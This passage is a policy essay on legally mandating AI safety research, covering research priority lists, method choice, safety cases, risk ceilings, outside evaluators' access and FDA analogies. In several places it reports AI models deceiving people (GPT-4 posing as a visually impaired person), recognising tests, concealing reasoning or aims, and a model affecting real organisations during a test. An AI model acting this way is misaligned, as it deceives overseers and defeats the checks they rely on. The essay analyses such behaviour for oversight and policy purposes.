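Legislators could use lists that experts have already drawn up. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Eight senior academics drafted it from earlier agendas, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and AISI, and revised it over several rounds of comments from participants. It leaves out policy research and sorts technical research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling them after release.

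The International AI Safety Report 2026 came from a more formal process. More than 30 writers produced it under Yoshua Bengio, and a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations reviewed it. The writers had full discretion over the content. The report makes no policy recommendations, so it is a guide to where evidence is missing and not strictly a list of priorities.

AISI's research agenda comes from the staff of one government body. It covers dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, criminal misuse and loss of human control, along with remedies such as safeguards and alignment. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) now also describes monitoring as a priority. An agency can settle on such a list quickly, but the list reflects what its government wants. When ministers renamed the institute in February 2025, they said it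 would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

Surveys can include researchers who weren't invited to join a committee. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, and about 70% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. That supports more safety research in general but doesn't help choose an area. A 2025 survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, is more useful because it had 53 specialists rate 105 research areas by importance and tractability. Tests for dangerous abilities and the monitoring of AI agents were rated highly. The survey had about half as many respondents as areas, so small differences in the ranking mean little.

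All of these sources except the general AI Impacts survey give high priority to testing for dangerous abilities and to monitoring or controlling models. The lists should carry some weight, but less than four independent judgements would, because the same people and texts recur across them. Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report and helped plan the Singapore Consensus, which took the report's first edition as its starting point. Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann worked on both.

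The sources disagree most about present harms. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but the 2026 edition dropped them to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. By contrast, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* added a fourth area, helping society withstand AI failures and misuse, and its priorities include addressing sexual abuse images and harm to users' mental health. Of the scenarios in the AI Impacts survey, the spread of false information worried researchers most, and 86% thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

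### The case for present harms first

Some critics would put harms such as discrimination and fraud at the top of the list. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors argued in March 2023 that talk of hypothetical superhuman AI distracts from the existing exploitation of workers and concentration of power. These critics have an advantage in evidence because present harms have identifiable victims. Researchers can count those victims and see whether a remedy works.

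A mandate on frontier developers may not be the best way to study every present harm. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington gave three open models more than 500 real CVs, changing only the names. The models favored names associated with white people 85% of the time. The researchers needed no help from a developer, so grants suit this work well. When a company finds discrimination in its product, it is more important to require a fix than to require research.

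The 2026 Consensus similarly considers the science on sexual abuse images comparatively mature and blames slow adoption of existing tools. It adds that known methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. Naming these harms in a research mandate could even let companies delay using those methods while they study problems they already know how to solve.

The case for naming fraud research is stronger. The victims are usually not the developer's customers, and only the developer's logs show how criminals used its model before they contacted anyone. Researchers could also measure progress by how much fraudulent use a new detector catches. A mandate should include research of this kind. The choice of areas should depend less on whether a harm is present or future than on whether developers hold the missing evidence and lack a reason to use it.

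### Two clauses from 2023

Lists also go out of date quickly. For example, a legislator at the end of 2023 might have had to choose between two clauses.

A broad mandate could read, "A developer shall conduct or fund research to make its AI models safe, secure and consistent with human values." H.R. 6088, an October 2023 bill in Congress, used similar terms. It would have had the National Academy of Sciences run a grant programme for safe AI and identify the areas that needed more research, but it placed no duty on companies and never became law. AGORA's *Ensuring Safe and Ethical AI Development Through SAFE AI Research Grants* reproduces the bill's text.

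The narrow clause reads: "A developer shall devote at least a third of its required research to explaining the internal activity of its models by means of sparse autoencoders." This would have seemed well informed. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set, in the hope that each feature means one thing. If *x* is the activity, *x̂* is the reconstruction and *f* is the list of feature strengths, training minimises

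‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The first term makes the reconstruction accurate, and the second keeps most features at zero. Two influential papers had shown promising results that autumn, and within months the method produced the Golden Gate Bridge feature described at the start.

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published disappointing results for sparse autoencoders. It had tested ways to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request not seen in training. A simple weighted sum of the model's raw activity worked almost perfectly, while detectors based on sparse autoencoder features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar requests. The team decided to put less work into sparse autoencoders, and some months later it also gave up on fully reverse-engineering networks.

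Under the narrow clause, DeepMind could not have acted on its own findings until the legislature changed the law. Such a delay wastes more compute when a developer's compute is growing. Suppose the compute a developer must spend on a method grows 2.5-fold a year, evidence against the method emerges after one year, and the legislature removes the clause two years after that. The developer spends 1 unit on the method before the evidence emerges and 2.5 + 6.25 = 8.75 units afterwards, so about 90% of the required research comes after there is evidence against the method.

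Despite DeepMind's result, the method could still be useful for other purposes. Later in 2025, Anthropic used sparse autoencoder features to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, and found internal signs that the model recognised tests. DeepMind itself released a new set of sparse autoencoders for outside researchers that December. It would have been a mistake for a law in March 2025 either to require the method or to ban it.

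The broad clause would have let both companies follow the evidence, but it would also have let them avoid every difficult subject, since a developer could have complied by reducing factual errors. Neither the broad clause nor the narrow one would have led anybody to study written reasoning in particular, which became important only after OpenAI introduced reasoning models in 2024.

A better clause would have named a problem and required "research on detecting when a model conceals its abilities, intentions or actions from the people overseeing it". It would have covered work on sparse autoencoders, the simpler detectors that beat them, models' written reasoning and their ability to recognize tests, while leaving the choice of method open. A legislator could have thought of it in 2023. In March of that year, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had hired a worker during a test and told the worker it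 was a person with poor eyesight. But the clause would not have covered abuse of openly released models, which the 2026 Consensus treats as urgent. Even a law that names well-chosen problems therefore needs a list of them, and somebody has to revise it.

Findings can also become outdated within months. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* gave a reassuring account of written reasoning. In OpenAI's later tests, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed instructions to alter its reasoning only 1.7% of the time, for texts of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments). GPT-5.6 Sol did so 16.1% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%, Financial Express reports. A panel that met that spring might reasonably have left the subject off its list, but by autumn the omission would have looked like a mistake.

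### Who should set and revise the list

A legislature has the best claim to decide which risks matter most, and companies can plan around a statute. But a legislature is also the slowest to revise its choices. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, warn that early policy choices tend to persist and shape later ones. They recommend that any threshold in an AI law come with a way to update it or replace the metric entirely. A law that names research areas should likewise include a way to revise or replace them.

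An agency can move faster, though a binding American rule may still take the one to two years mentioned earlier. It can issue voluntary standards sooner. AISI plans to publish drafts within weeks, covering monitoring, risk management and openness about automated research, according to Inc. Russia. But an agency is vulnerable to political pressure, as the British government's instruction on bias shows.

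Expert panels know the subject and can meet often. Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls itself a living document, and the second meeting took place 13 months after the first. But a document that needs wide agreement tends to include everybody's favourite subject, and the Consensus doesn't rank its areas. Its contributors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, who have knowledge that nobody else has, but if a list were binding, they would be choosing their own employers' obligations.

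American law allows a panel's list to bind companies if a government official supervises the panel. Health insurers, for example, must pay for the preventive treatments that a panel of medical experts recommends. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement because the health secretary appoints the experts, can remove them, and can review their recommendations. This control also creates the risk that a secretary will dismiss a whole panel, as the secretary did in June 2025 with a separate 17-member panel on vaccines.

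The companies could also propose their own areas each year, with outsiders free to object. The companies know their models best and would notice a new problem first. But their commercial interests may conflict with the research their own staff consider urgent. In the dispute over readable reasoning, OpenAI's researchers thought the subject urgent while the company was selling a model whose reasoning was less readable. Outsiders can object only to what they know about, and much of the relevant evidence is held inside the companies.

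In a workable arrangement, the statute would set the three criteria and a first list of problems. A panel, with company staff advising but not voting, would propose changes every year, and the agency would have perhaps 90 days to adopt each one or publish its reasons for refusing. Each area would lapse after three years unless the agency renewed it, so a mistaken choice would not stay on the list through neglect. A company could ask to replace a listed problem with one it thought more urgent, provided it published the request. DeepMind's results of March 2025 would have been good grounds for such a request.

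### Minimum shares or a single total

A list of research areas has more force if each area has its own minimum share, but small shares can be useless. A developer with 100 units of compute and a 5% floor must spend at least 5 units on safety research. If the law divides the floor equally among five areas, each gets 1 unit. If a worthwhile experiment on retraining a large model takes 2 units, no area's share is enough to run one. The equal split also prevents the developer from concentrating on what its staff do best.

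If the law sets only a single total of 5 units, the developer can run large experiments, but it will probably choose the areas that benefit it most and might devote nothing to readable reasoning. The law could instead reserve part of the total for the listed problems and let the developer choose among them. Reserving half would set aside 2.5 units, enough for one large experiment on a neglected problem.

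Every developer might then choose the same problem. If each company's choices were published, the panel could see any area they had neglected and give it its own minimum share for a year or two. This is better than setting separate minimums at the start, when nobody knows which areas companies will avoid.

A required share of compute also suits some research areas better than others. Retraining a model to find the cause of its misbehaviour takes a lot of compute, whereas designing a test that a model can't recognise mainly takes skilled people. A strict compute minimum for evaluation research would encourage companies to run existing tests more often rather than design new ones. In areas like this, the law could let a company meet the requirement with an agreed number of full-time researchers instead, as long as they had enough compute for their work.

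## Who should choose the methods

A law can specify a research problem without prescribing a method. For example, to detect whether a model hides its aims, a developer could read the model's written reasoning, search its internal activity for signs of deception, or plant a hidden aim in a copy of the model and see whether the developer's staff can find it. The law could leave this choice to the developer, or give some or all of it to a regulator or another outside body.

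### Four arrangements

Developers have the most freedom when they choose their own methods and only have to report on them. California's SB 53 treats risk practices this way. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's own protocols and also serves as the document that the law requires. Under a similar research mandate, a developer could spend all its hours of research on hidden aims reading models' chains of thought, and publish a yearly account. The regulator could check that the account was accurate, but couldn't object that the method was weak.

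A law could instead require a result and let the developer choose the method. For example, a government laboratory might plant hidden aims in 20 copies of the developer's model and mix them with 20 unaltered copies. The developer would have to find at least 19 of the planted aims and wrongly flag no more than one unaltered copy. If no existing method were good enough, the developer would have to invent one.

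The regulator has more say over the methods if it must approve the developer's research plan. The developer might propose to plant twelve kinds of hidden aim in its newest model, compare three ways of detecting them, and invite an outside team to try to defeat the best one. The regulator could send the plan back because the planted aims were too easy to find, but it would not write a new one itself.

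The developer has the least freedom when an outside body chooses the methods and the developer supplies money, compute or access. A university group might ask for ten saved versions of a model from different stages of training, and enough compute to find out when the model began to hide its aims. The developer would have to provide both even if it thought the project misguided. Joint institutes and industry levies work the same way.

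### The argument for letting developers choose

Supporters of letting developers choose the methods argue that developers know their own models best, that methods change within months, and that several companies choosing separately are unlikely to make the same mistake.

Fortune (2026) observed in August that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies, and even advocates of strict rules agree. But part of the companies' advantage comes from access rather than skill. In the Anthropic experiment described earlier, only the teams with access to the model's internals and training data found its hidden objective.

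Companies also decide how much time outsiders get. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, five business days with its Astra model before release, but gave it only four. According to a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A law that guaranteed access and time would shrink the developers' advantage, though someone who has worked on a model for a year would still know things that were never written down.

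Safety research methods change quickly, which is a good reason not to write them into law. Sparse autoencoders went from promising to disappointing in about 18 months, roughly as long as an American agency takes to make one rule. But an outside body can change its methods without making a rule. According to thezvi, the research non-profit Transluce will spend only six weeks on its first assessment inside OpenAI, so it could try a different approach soon afterwards.

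Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic the following year, argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) that AI is developing too fast to wait for good research on its risks, which could take decades to mature. He thinks companies should treat early safety commitments like a "minimum viable product", releasing rough risk practices early, noticing the problems and revising them. In his view, critics would do better to ask how often a company revises its practices, and whether it lists and eventually resolves the important open questions, than to complain that the first version lacks rigour. He wants policymakers to encourage this process rather than impose detailed rules or wait for the science to mature.

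To detect hidden aims, a developer following this approach would start using an imperfect detector now, record what it missed, and replace it when a better one appeared. This is probably faster than waiting for a regulator to endorse a detector, but a company can also revise a practice for its own convenience.

The value of variety depends on how independent the developers' choices are. Suppose each of five developers picks a detector with a 30% chance of missing one kind of hidden aim. If the detectors fail independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If a regulator makes everyone use the same detector, the chance is 30%. If there is a 50% chance that the developers all copy one another, and their detectors otherwise fail independently, the chance that all five miss it is about 15%.

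Developers read the same papers and hire the same people, so some copying is likely. One company's success helps the others only if it shares the method. Outsiders can also supply variety, as long as more than one of them chooses. Having one agency pick a single method for everyone would be worse than letting developers or several outsiders choose.

### The argument against

Critics reply that developers favour research that helps their products. This objection matters less for the choice of methods than for the choice of areas, because a law that requires work on hidden aims already excludes most product research. The remaining overlap can be harmless, since a tool that catches a hidden aim early in training improves both the product and its safety. For example, Goodfire, the interpretability company among OpenAI's four outside assessors, will help debug training runs, and OpenAI's own researchers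 are the "primary audience" for its work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

A more serious worry is that developers will avoid methods that might reveal problems. They can choose a test that is unlikely to find any, and then they have no results to suppress. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden aim. If it does, a weak test would detect the aim 10% of the time and a strong test 80% of the time. Neither test gives false alarms.

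| | Weak test | Strong test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the developer gets bad news | 2% | 16% |
| Chance of a hidden aim after a clean result | 18% | 5% |

If either test came back clean, the developer could truthfully report that it had found no hidden aim, but a clean result from the weak test leaves the danger almost unchanged. A company that fears a delayed release has a reason to choose the weak test, and a regulator who sees only the report may not notice.

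It is hard to establish whether companies behave like this. They do publish some unwelcome findings, such as Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos 5 had affected real organisations during a test. OpenAI also accepts that a company can fool itself, and says that outside assessments give it "additional protections against self-confirmation".

CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of the safety researchers OpenAI fired in October believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account. Even if OpenAI is right, employees who believe Balesni may avoid awkward questions.

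The companies' written commitments give firmer evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores the safety frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so the immaturity of the science does not fully explain the low scores. The scores measure what the documents promise, and a company may do better or worse in practice.

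Most of the frameworks describe open research directions instead of specific protections against models that escape human control. This shows that, without a requirement, developers will name research they might do but won't commit to doing it. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened without a clear explanation.

A dispute over Anthropic's policy shows how hard it is to tell whether a change improves a safety policy or weakens it. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its safeguards for a fourth, more dangerous level of model by the time it reached the third level. In May 2025 it released its first third-level model, Claude 4 Opus, without publishing the detailed warning signs the promise covered. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* treated this as a broken promise. Anthropic replied that it had changed the system in October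 2024, and that its policy still specified which abilities would put a model in the fourth level. The change might well have been sensible, but readers had to find it in a marked-up copy of the policy because it wasn't in the main list of revisions.

Karnofsky's approach therefore needs the added condition that developers publish each change of method and the reason for it. They should otherwise be free to change their methods as often as they like. Developers can be trusted more to invent methods than to judge whether those methods work, so somebody else should choose the tests.

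### When each arrangement works

Cary Coglianese, a law professor, and David Lazer, a political scientist, offer a way to choose between the arrangements in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). They point out that a government can intervene when a firm plans, by requiring it to make a plan; when it acts, by prescribing a technology; or when its actions have produced a result, by setting a standard for that result. The best choice depends on whether the regulator can measure the result and whether the firms are alike.

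| | The regulator can measure the result | The regulator can't measure the result |
|---|---|---|
| Firms are alike | Set a result or prescribe a method | Prescribe a method |
| Firms differ | Set a result | Require a plan |

Food safety shows why plans are useful. An inspector can't test every can of soup, and a soup factory has different weak points from a fish plant. The law can instead require each business to work out where contamination might enter and how to prevent it.

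A regulator can't prescribe a method that works for an open research problem, because nobody knows one. An outside body that chooses experiments can try several methods and drop the ones that fail. This arrangement suits problems that all developers share but each would rather not examine, provided the outside body has enough access. Reporting alone is enough where a developer already wants the result, or where customers can tell a good report from a bad one.

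Frontier developers' models differ in ways that affect which methods can detect hidden aims. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does more of its reasoning without writing it down than earlier models did, so a detector that reads written reasoning may work on a competitor's model and fail on Astra. This is a reason against prescribing one method for all developers. A regulator could instead set a result for developers to achieve or approve each developer's plan, depending on whether it can measure success.

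### Whether a regulator can measure hidden aims

Chance error in the test with 20 planted aims is manageable. A detector that catches only 80% of such aims on average would find at least 19 of the 20 about 7% of the time, and the regulator could lower that figure by planting more aims.

Nobody knows whether the hidden aims planted in models to test detectors resemble those that training might produce by accident. A detector could catch 95% of planted aims and only 40% of accidental ones, and the test would not reveal the difference. To find out, the regulator would need examples of accidental hidden aims, which current methods may miss.

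Models may also behave differently because they recognise the test. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had exploited a similar weakness in emissions rules by programming its diesel cars to detect a test and reduce pollution while it lasted. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software deliberately, but a model could learn to do the same without anyone at the developer intending it. NPR quotes Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as writing that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" when models think that nobody is watching.

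A test result also depends on the tools and instructions around the model, which OpenAI calls the "harness." OpenAI says the harness can change how a system uses tools or recovers from mistakes. A company could therefore pass a government test with one harness and sell the model with another. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results become less reliable as tests move from single models to groups of interacting agents.

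Measurement still has some use despite these problems. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, told NPR there was "pretty strong evidence" that current models don't cheat on tasks to serve goals beyond those tasks. But Mallen doubts that researchers can infer much from test results about settings they haven't tested. A regulator can measure whether a sandbox contains a model, and roughly how well a detector finds planted aims, but not yet whether a model hides its aims.

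By Coglianese and Lazer's criteria, the government should set the results that containment must achieve and approve developers' plans for work on hidden aims. Plan approval suits the frontier industry unusually well because the industry is small. A food regulator oversees thousands of food plants, but an AI regulator might read ten plans a year and would have time to question the researchers behind each one. It could also require detectors to reach a minimum score at finding deliberately planted aims, which is easier than finding hidden aims that were not planted.

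A bad regulator could still ruin this arrangement. If approval took six months, the methods might be out of date before the work began. The law could let developers start immediately and change methods by giving notice, with the regulator free to object later. The regulator would also need staff who can recognise a test designed to find nothing. They could ask the company what result would make it change its plans for the model. If the company can't name one, the test is probably weak.

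Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would let developers propose methods but give government the final decision. Under ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, each developer's framework has to explain how it evaluates a risk and why those techniques are sufficient. Every framework must cover five risks, and hidden aims would fall under the one that includes misalignment and loss of control. A regulator would set minimum standards using evidence from developers, government analysts and independent researchers. Developers would contribute their expertise to these standards but would not write them.

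Under ARI's plan, standards could become more protective but never less. If a developer proved that a better safety measure worked, the regulator could respond by requiring it of everyone at the next review. This might encourage a leading company, because its rivals would have to catch up. It might also discourage a company from proving that an expensive method works, because the company would then have to keep using it. A separate research requirement would reduce that danger, since the company would have to do some research anyway.

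### Safety cases and risk ceilings

A law can also force a developer to do research without naming an area or a method. One way is to require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer that can't make the argument can't use or release the system, so it has a commercial reason to find the missing evidence.

Stelling and colleagues explain that safety cases for AI usually argue that the model isn't capable of the harm, that safeguards would prevent it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it. A developer with a weak model can argue that the model couldn't carry out a hidden plan even if it had one. As its models improve, this argument stops working, and the developer has to show either that it would catch a hidden plan or that the model has none. Both require methods for detecting hidden aims.

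Apollo Research's assessment of OpenAI gives an idea of the evidence a law might require. According to thezvi, Apollo will examine four claims: training didn't reward subversion, demanding tests don't elicit it, models haven't attempted it inside the company, and any reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. Suppose a law required OpenAI to prove all four before using a model internally, and OpenAI couldn't prove the last. It could keep the model's reasoning readable, hold the model back, or do interpretability research to develop a detector that works on the model's internal activity, even if the law never mentioned interpretability.

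Anthropic and METR have tried a milder version, in which METR reviewed the argument in one of Anthropic's risk reports instead of building its own. Anthropic shared drafts, METR asked for more evidence, and both then revised their documents (METR, 2025). This takes less of the outside reviewers' time, but they may overlook a danger that the company left out.

A risk ceiling goes further by setting a numerical limit on the danger, such as the 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month described earlier. The AI Futures Project would apply that limit to a weighted average of several outside assessors' estimates.

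Assessors count uncertainty as risk, so a developer benefits from research that reduces uncertainty. Suppose three equally weighted assessors estimate a developer's monthly risk at 0.6%, 1% and 2%. The average is 1.2%, which is over the limit. The most worried assessor explains that nobody can tell whether the model hides its aims. If the developer finds a convincing way to check, and the check finds no sign of hidden aims, that assessor might lower the estimate to 1.1%. The average would then fall to 0.9%, and the developer could continue.

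The developer could also get under the limit by withdrawing the model, adding monitors or choosing a safer but more expensive design. The AI Futures Project considers this flexibility a major advantage. A compute floor rewards hours spent on research, whether or not the research improves safety.

But the group also objects to its own proposal, because a ceiling may do little for long-run alignment research. Suppose the developer can fund only one of two projects. A better monitor would lower its estimated risk from 1.2% to 0.9% this month. A new theory of how training produces hidden aims would not lower risk for three years, but would then greatly reduce the risk from much stronger models. The developer will fund the monitor, because only that project keeps it under this month's limit.

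One reply is that the long run may be short. In the group's example, AI systems go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts in 18 months. A company that expects this has a reason to start on its next safety case now. This argument is convincing for research on the next model or two, but a company might still wait for a competitor to do the more basic work and publish it.

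Legislators could also announce that the ceiling will fall, since a fixed ceiling could increase the total risk by slowing companies down. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe every month for 18 months would together have about a 42% chance of causing one. If the ceiling slowed them down so that the same period lasted 30 months, the chance would be about 60%. A falling ceiling would prevent this increase and give companies a reason to invest early, provided they believed that the government would not relent.

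Finally, assessors could ask for evidence about future models as well as current ones. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies may need plans for a training run that produces a more capable model than they expected. An assessor could reject such a plan if the company was not researching how to check that model. This would help, but assessors would have to judge research whose benefits nobody can yet see. A safety floor alongside the ceiling, as suggested earlier, would not rely on that judgement.

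Both approaches also require trustworthy assessors. Companies will press assessors to give low estimates, and the AI Futures Project doubts that it is easy to build an institution that resists this pressure.

### The dispute over evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began negotiating with outside evaluators who would work inside their offices. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in September that such evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without editorial control. OpenAI agreed within days, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access".

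The companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic first chose Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, but NPR points out that Accenture already works with a different part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

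Evaluators' financial ties to developers are a subtler problem. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies, but it gets free use of their models. It has disclosed that this and its access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. ARI proposes that developers pay evaluation fees into a fund run by the regulator, with a cap on the share of an evaluator's revenue that comes from any one developer. It also proposes that, if the market for evaluators matures, each developer choose one evaluator for each risk and the government assign another.

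Control over publication caused the sharpest disagreement. As late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict editorial control, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals, so they discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, had signed a letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

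By 8 October Anthropic's position had softened, according to one of Reuters' sources. Anthropic said that the Reuters report did not describe all its discussions accurately, and that the evaluators it already knew had control over their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. It kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports, but said it redacts confidential information as standard practice.

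The terms that followed vary widely. The table draws on Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, thezvi, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

| Company and evaluator | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data or model architecture | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can publicly question |
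| Anthropic and SecureBio | The chemical and biological chapter of one risk report | Limited | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Four claims about covert subversion | Selected models and records, and approved staff | Redactions of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | Selected models, tests and staff | No public results about internal-only models |

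OpenAI also limited METR to a narrow subject, the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Within that run, METR may set its own priorities and choose its own experiments. METR had asked to survey misalignment broadly, and OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed scope is smaller. METR therefore controls the methods, but OpenAI decided where METR could apply them. However good those methods are, they would not detect misalignment hidden in another run.

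Evaluators also have limited access to OpenAI's employees. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, complains that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to staff. Apollo can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can verify it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that the field has no agreed standards yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

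Anthropic's terms with METR are clearly better for independent research than OpenAI's, but both are voluntary, which can influence what evaluators write even when nobody censors them. After METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from their report, and the two evaluators edited its structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's feedback. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redactions, the report had lost nothing important to their conclusions. They also said that they had made judgment calls in writing the report partly because they didn't want to deter developers from inviting outsiders.

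### What the dispute means for outside researchers

An evaluator's verdict can be useful without all the evidence if readers trust the evaluator, but other scientists need to see the evidence behind research to reproduce it and build on it. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

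ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that withholding details made the work harder to check, but argued that the details would have shown rivals how to go faster. That work began before METR's new arrangement, so it doesn't test the new terms, but the same conflict between outside checking and secrecy will recur. If outside researchers discovered how a model came to hide its aims, their explanation might reveal how the company trains its models.

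Newcomers face the most restrictive terms. Anthropic's lowest tier of access requires researchers to get approval before publishing, which suits a contractor better than a doctoral student whose career depends on publishing. A ban on working at two companies would also prevent researchers from comparing how the same detector performs on both companies' models. Yet the field needs newcomers. NPR cites an estimate of a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide, and METR's chief executive says the organisation has struggled to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

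Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a law on outside evaluation would change this. Anthropic has also asked Congress to require an independent evaluator. But Quartz reports that under Anthropic's June proposal, developers would test their own models and the evaluator would review the results, so developers would still choose the methods.

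A law that gave outsiders part of the choice would have to let them pick the research question and the model as well as the method. It could reserve a tenth of each developer's required safety compute for projects that outsiders propose, set a minimum period of access, and protect employees who help them. If the developer and the outside researchers disagreed about a redaction, a government official with access to the full report could decide whether the need for secrecy justified it.

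## Research mandates in other industries

No frontier developer has worked under a research mandate, so the best evidence on how one might turn out comes from other industries. American law can require drug, chemical and pesticide companies to study their own products. Vehicle makers, gambling operators and cigarette companies have instead paid into bodies that commission research. Most of the studies required of drug and chemical companies concern a single product, so these requirements are closer to testing duties. They still show how often companies finish research required by law.

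### Drug studies ordered after approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often approves a drug before anyone knows its rarer side effects or the right dose for a child. It can then require the company to do further studies while selling the drug. The FDA chooses the question and the deadline. The company designs the study, sends the FDA its plan and pays for the work, though no rule sets how much it must spend.

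At the end of September 2024, companies owed the FDA 1,636 such studies, and 30% of them were behind schedule or had stopped early, according to the agency's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms*. By then, companies had fulfilled 35% of the 316 studies the FDA required in fiscal year 2018, and 24% were late. The FDA had released companies from another 20%, for example because a study was no longer feasible.

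Companies did better on studies that they had agreed to in writing but that no law required. They had fulfilled 69 of the 100 they agreed to in the same year. Companies probably agree more readily to easy studies, so this doesn't show that promises work better than legal duties.

The record also varies with the reason for the requirement.

| Purpose of the required study | Open studies | Off schedule |
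|---|---|---|
| Investigating serious safety risks | 885 | 25% |
| Testing the drug in children | 620 | 41% |
| Confirming the benefit of a drug approved early | 113 | 17% |

One explanation is that companies finish studies when they face penalties for not finishing them. The FDA can withdraw a drug's early approval if the company never confirms its benefit, and it can fine a company that neglects a safety study. Until February 2026, it could not fine companies for overdue studies in children. Those studies have the worst record, even though the FDA judges them more leniently by treating an extended deadline as the original one. But children are also harder to recruit, so penalties probably explain only part of the gap.

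### Paediatric studies

The Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003 lets the FDA require companies to study certain drugs in children. Congress passed it after a court ruled that the FDA had exceeded its authority by imposing a similar rule on its own. The duty applies to drugs with a new active ingredient or a new use, unless the drug is for a rare disease or the FDA grants a waiver. *The Dark Side of PREA* (Karst, 2026) reports that the FDA lists 541 products assessed under the Act since 2012.

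The most detailed review is *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* (McGonigle, Naci and colleagues, 2025). The FDA required pediatric studies for about a third of the 552 new drugs it approved between 2011 and 2023. The review followed the 338 studies required for drugs that stayed on the market. Of the 222 due by the end of 2024, companies had completed 24% by the original deadline and 55% in all. More than half had their timelines extended, by an average of 2.9 years. Ten years after a drug's approval, companies should have finished 92% of the studies but had finished about 60%.

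The FDA's own figures look much better. Its *Pediatric Study Progress* counts 481 studies completed by their due date and 341 that were not, so 59% were on time. This count covers a wider range of studies, but much of the difference probably comes from extended deadlines. An AI regulator could improve its statistics in the same way, so a law mandating research should require the regulator to publish the original deadlines as well as the extended ones.

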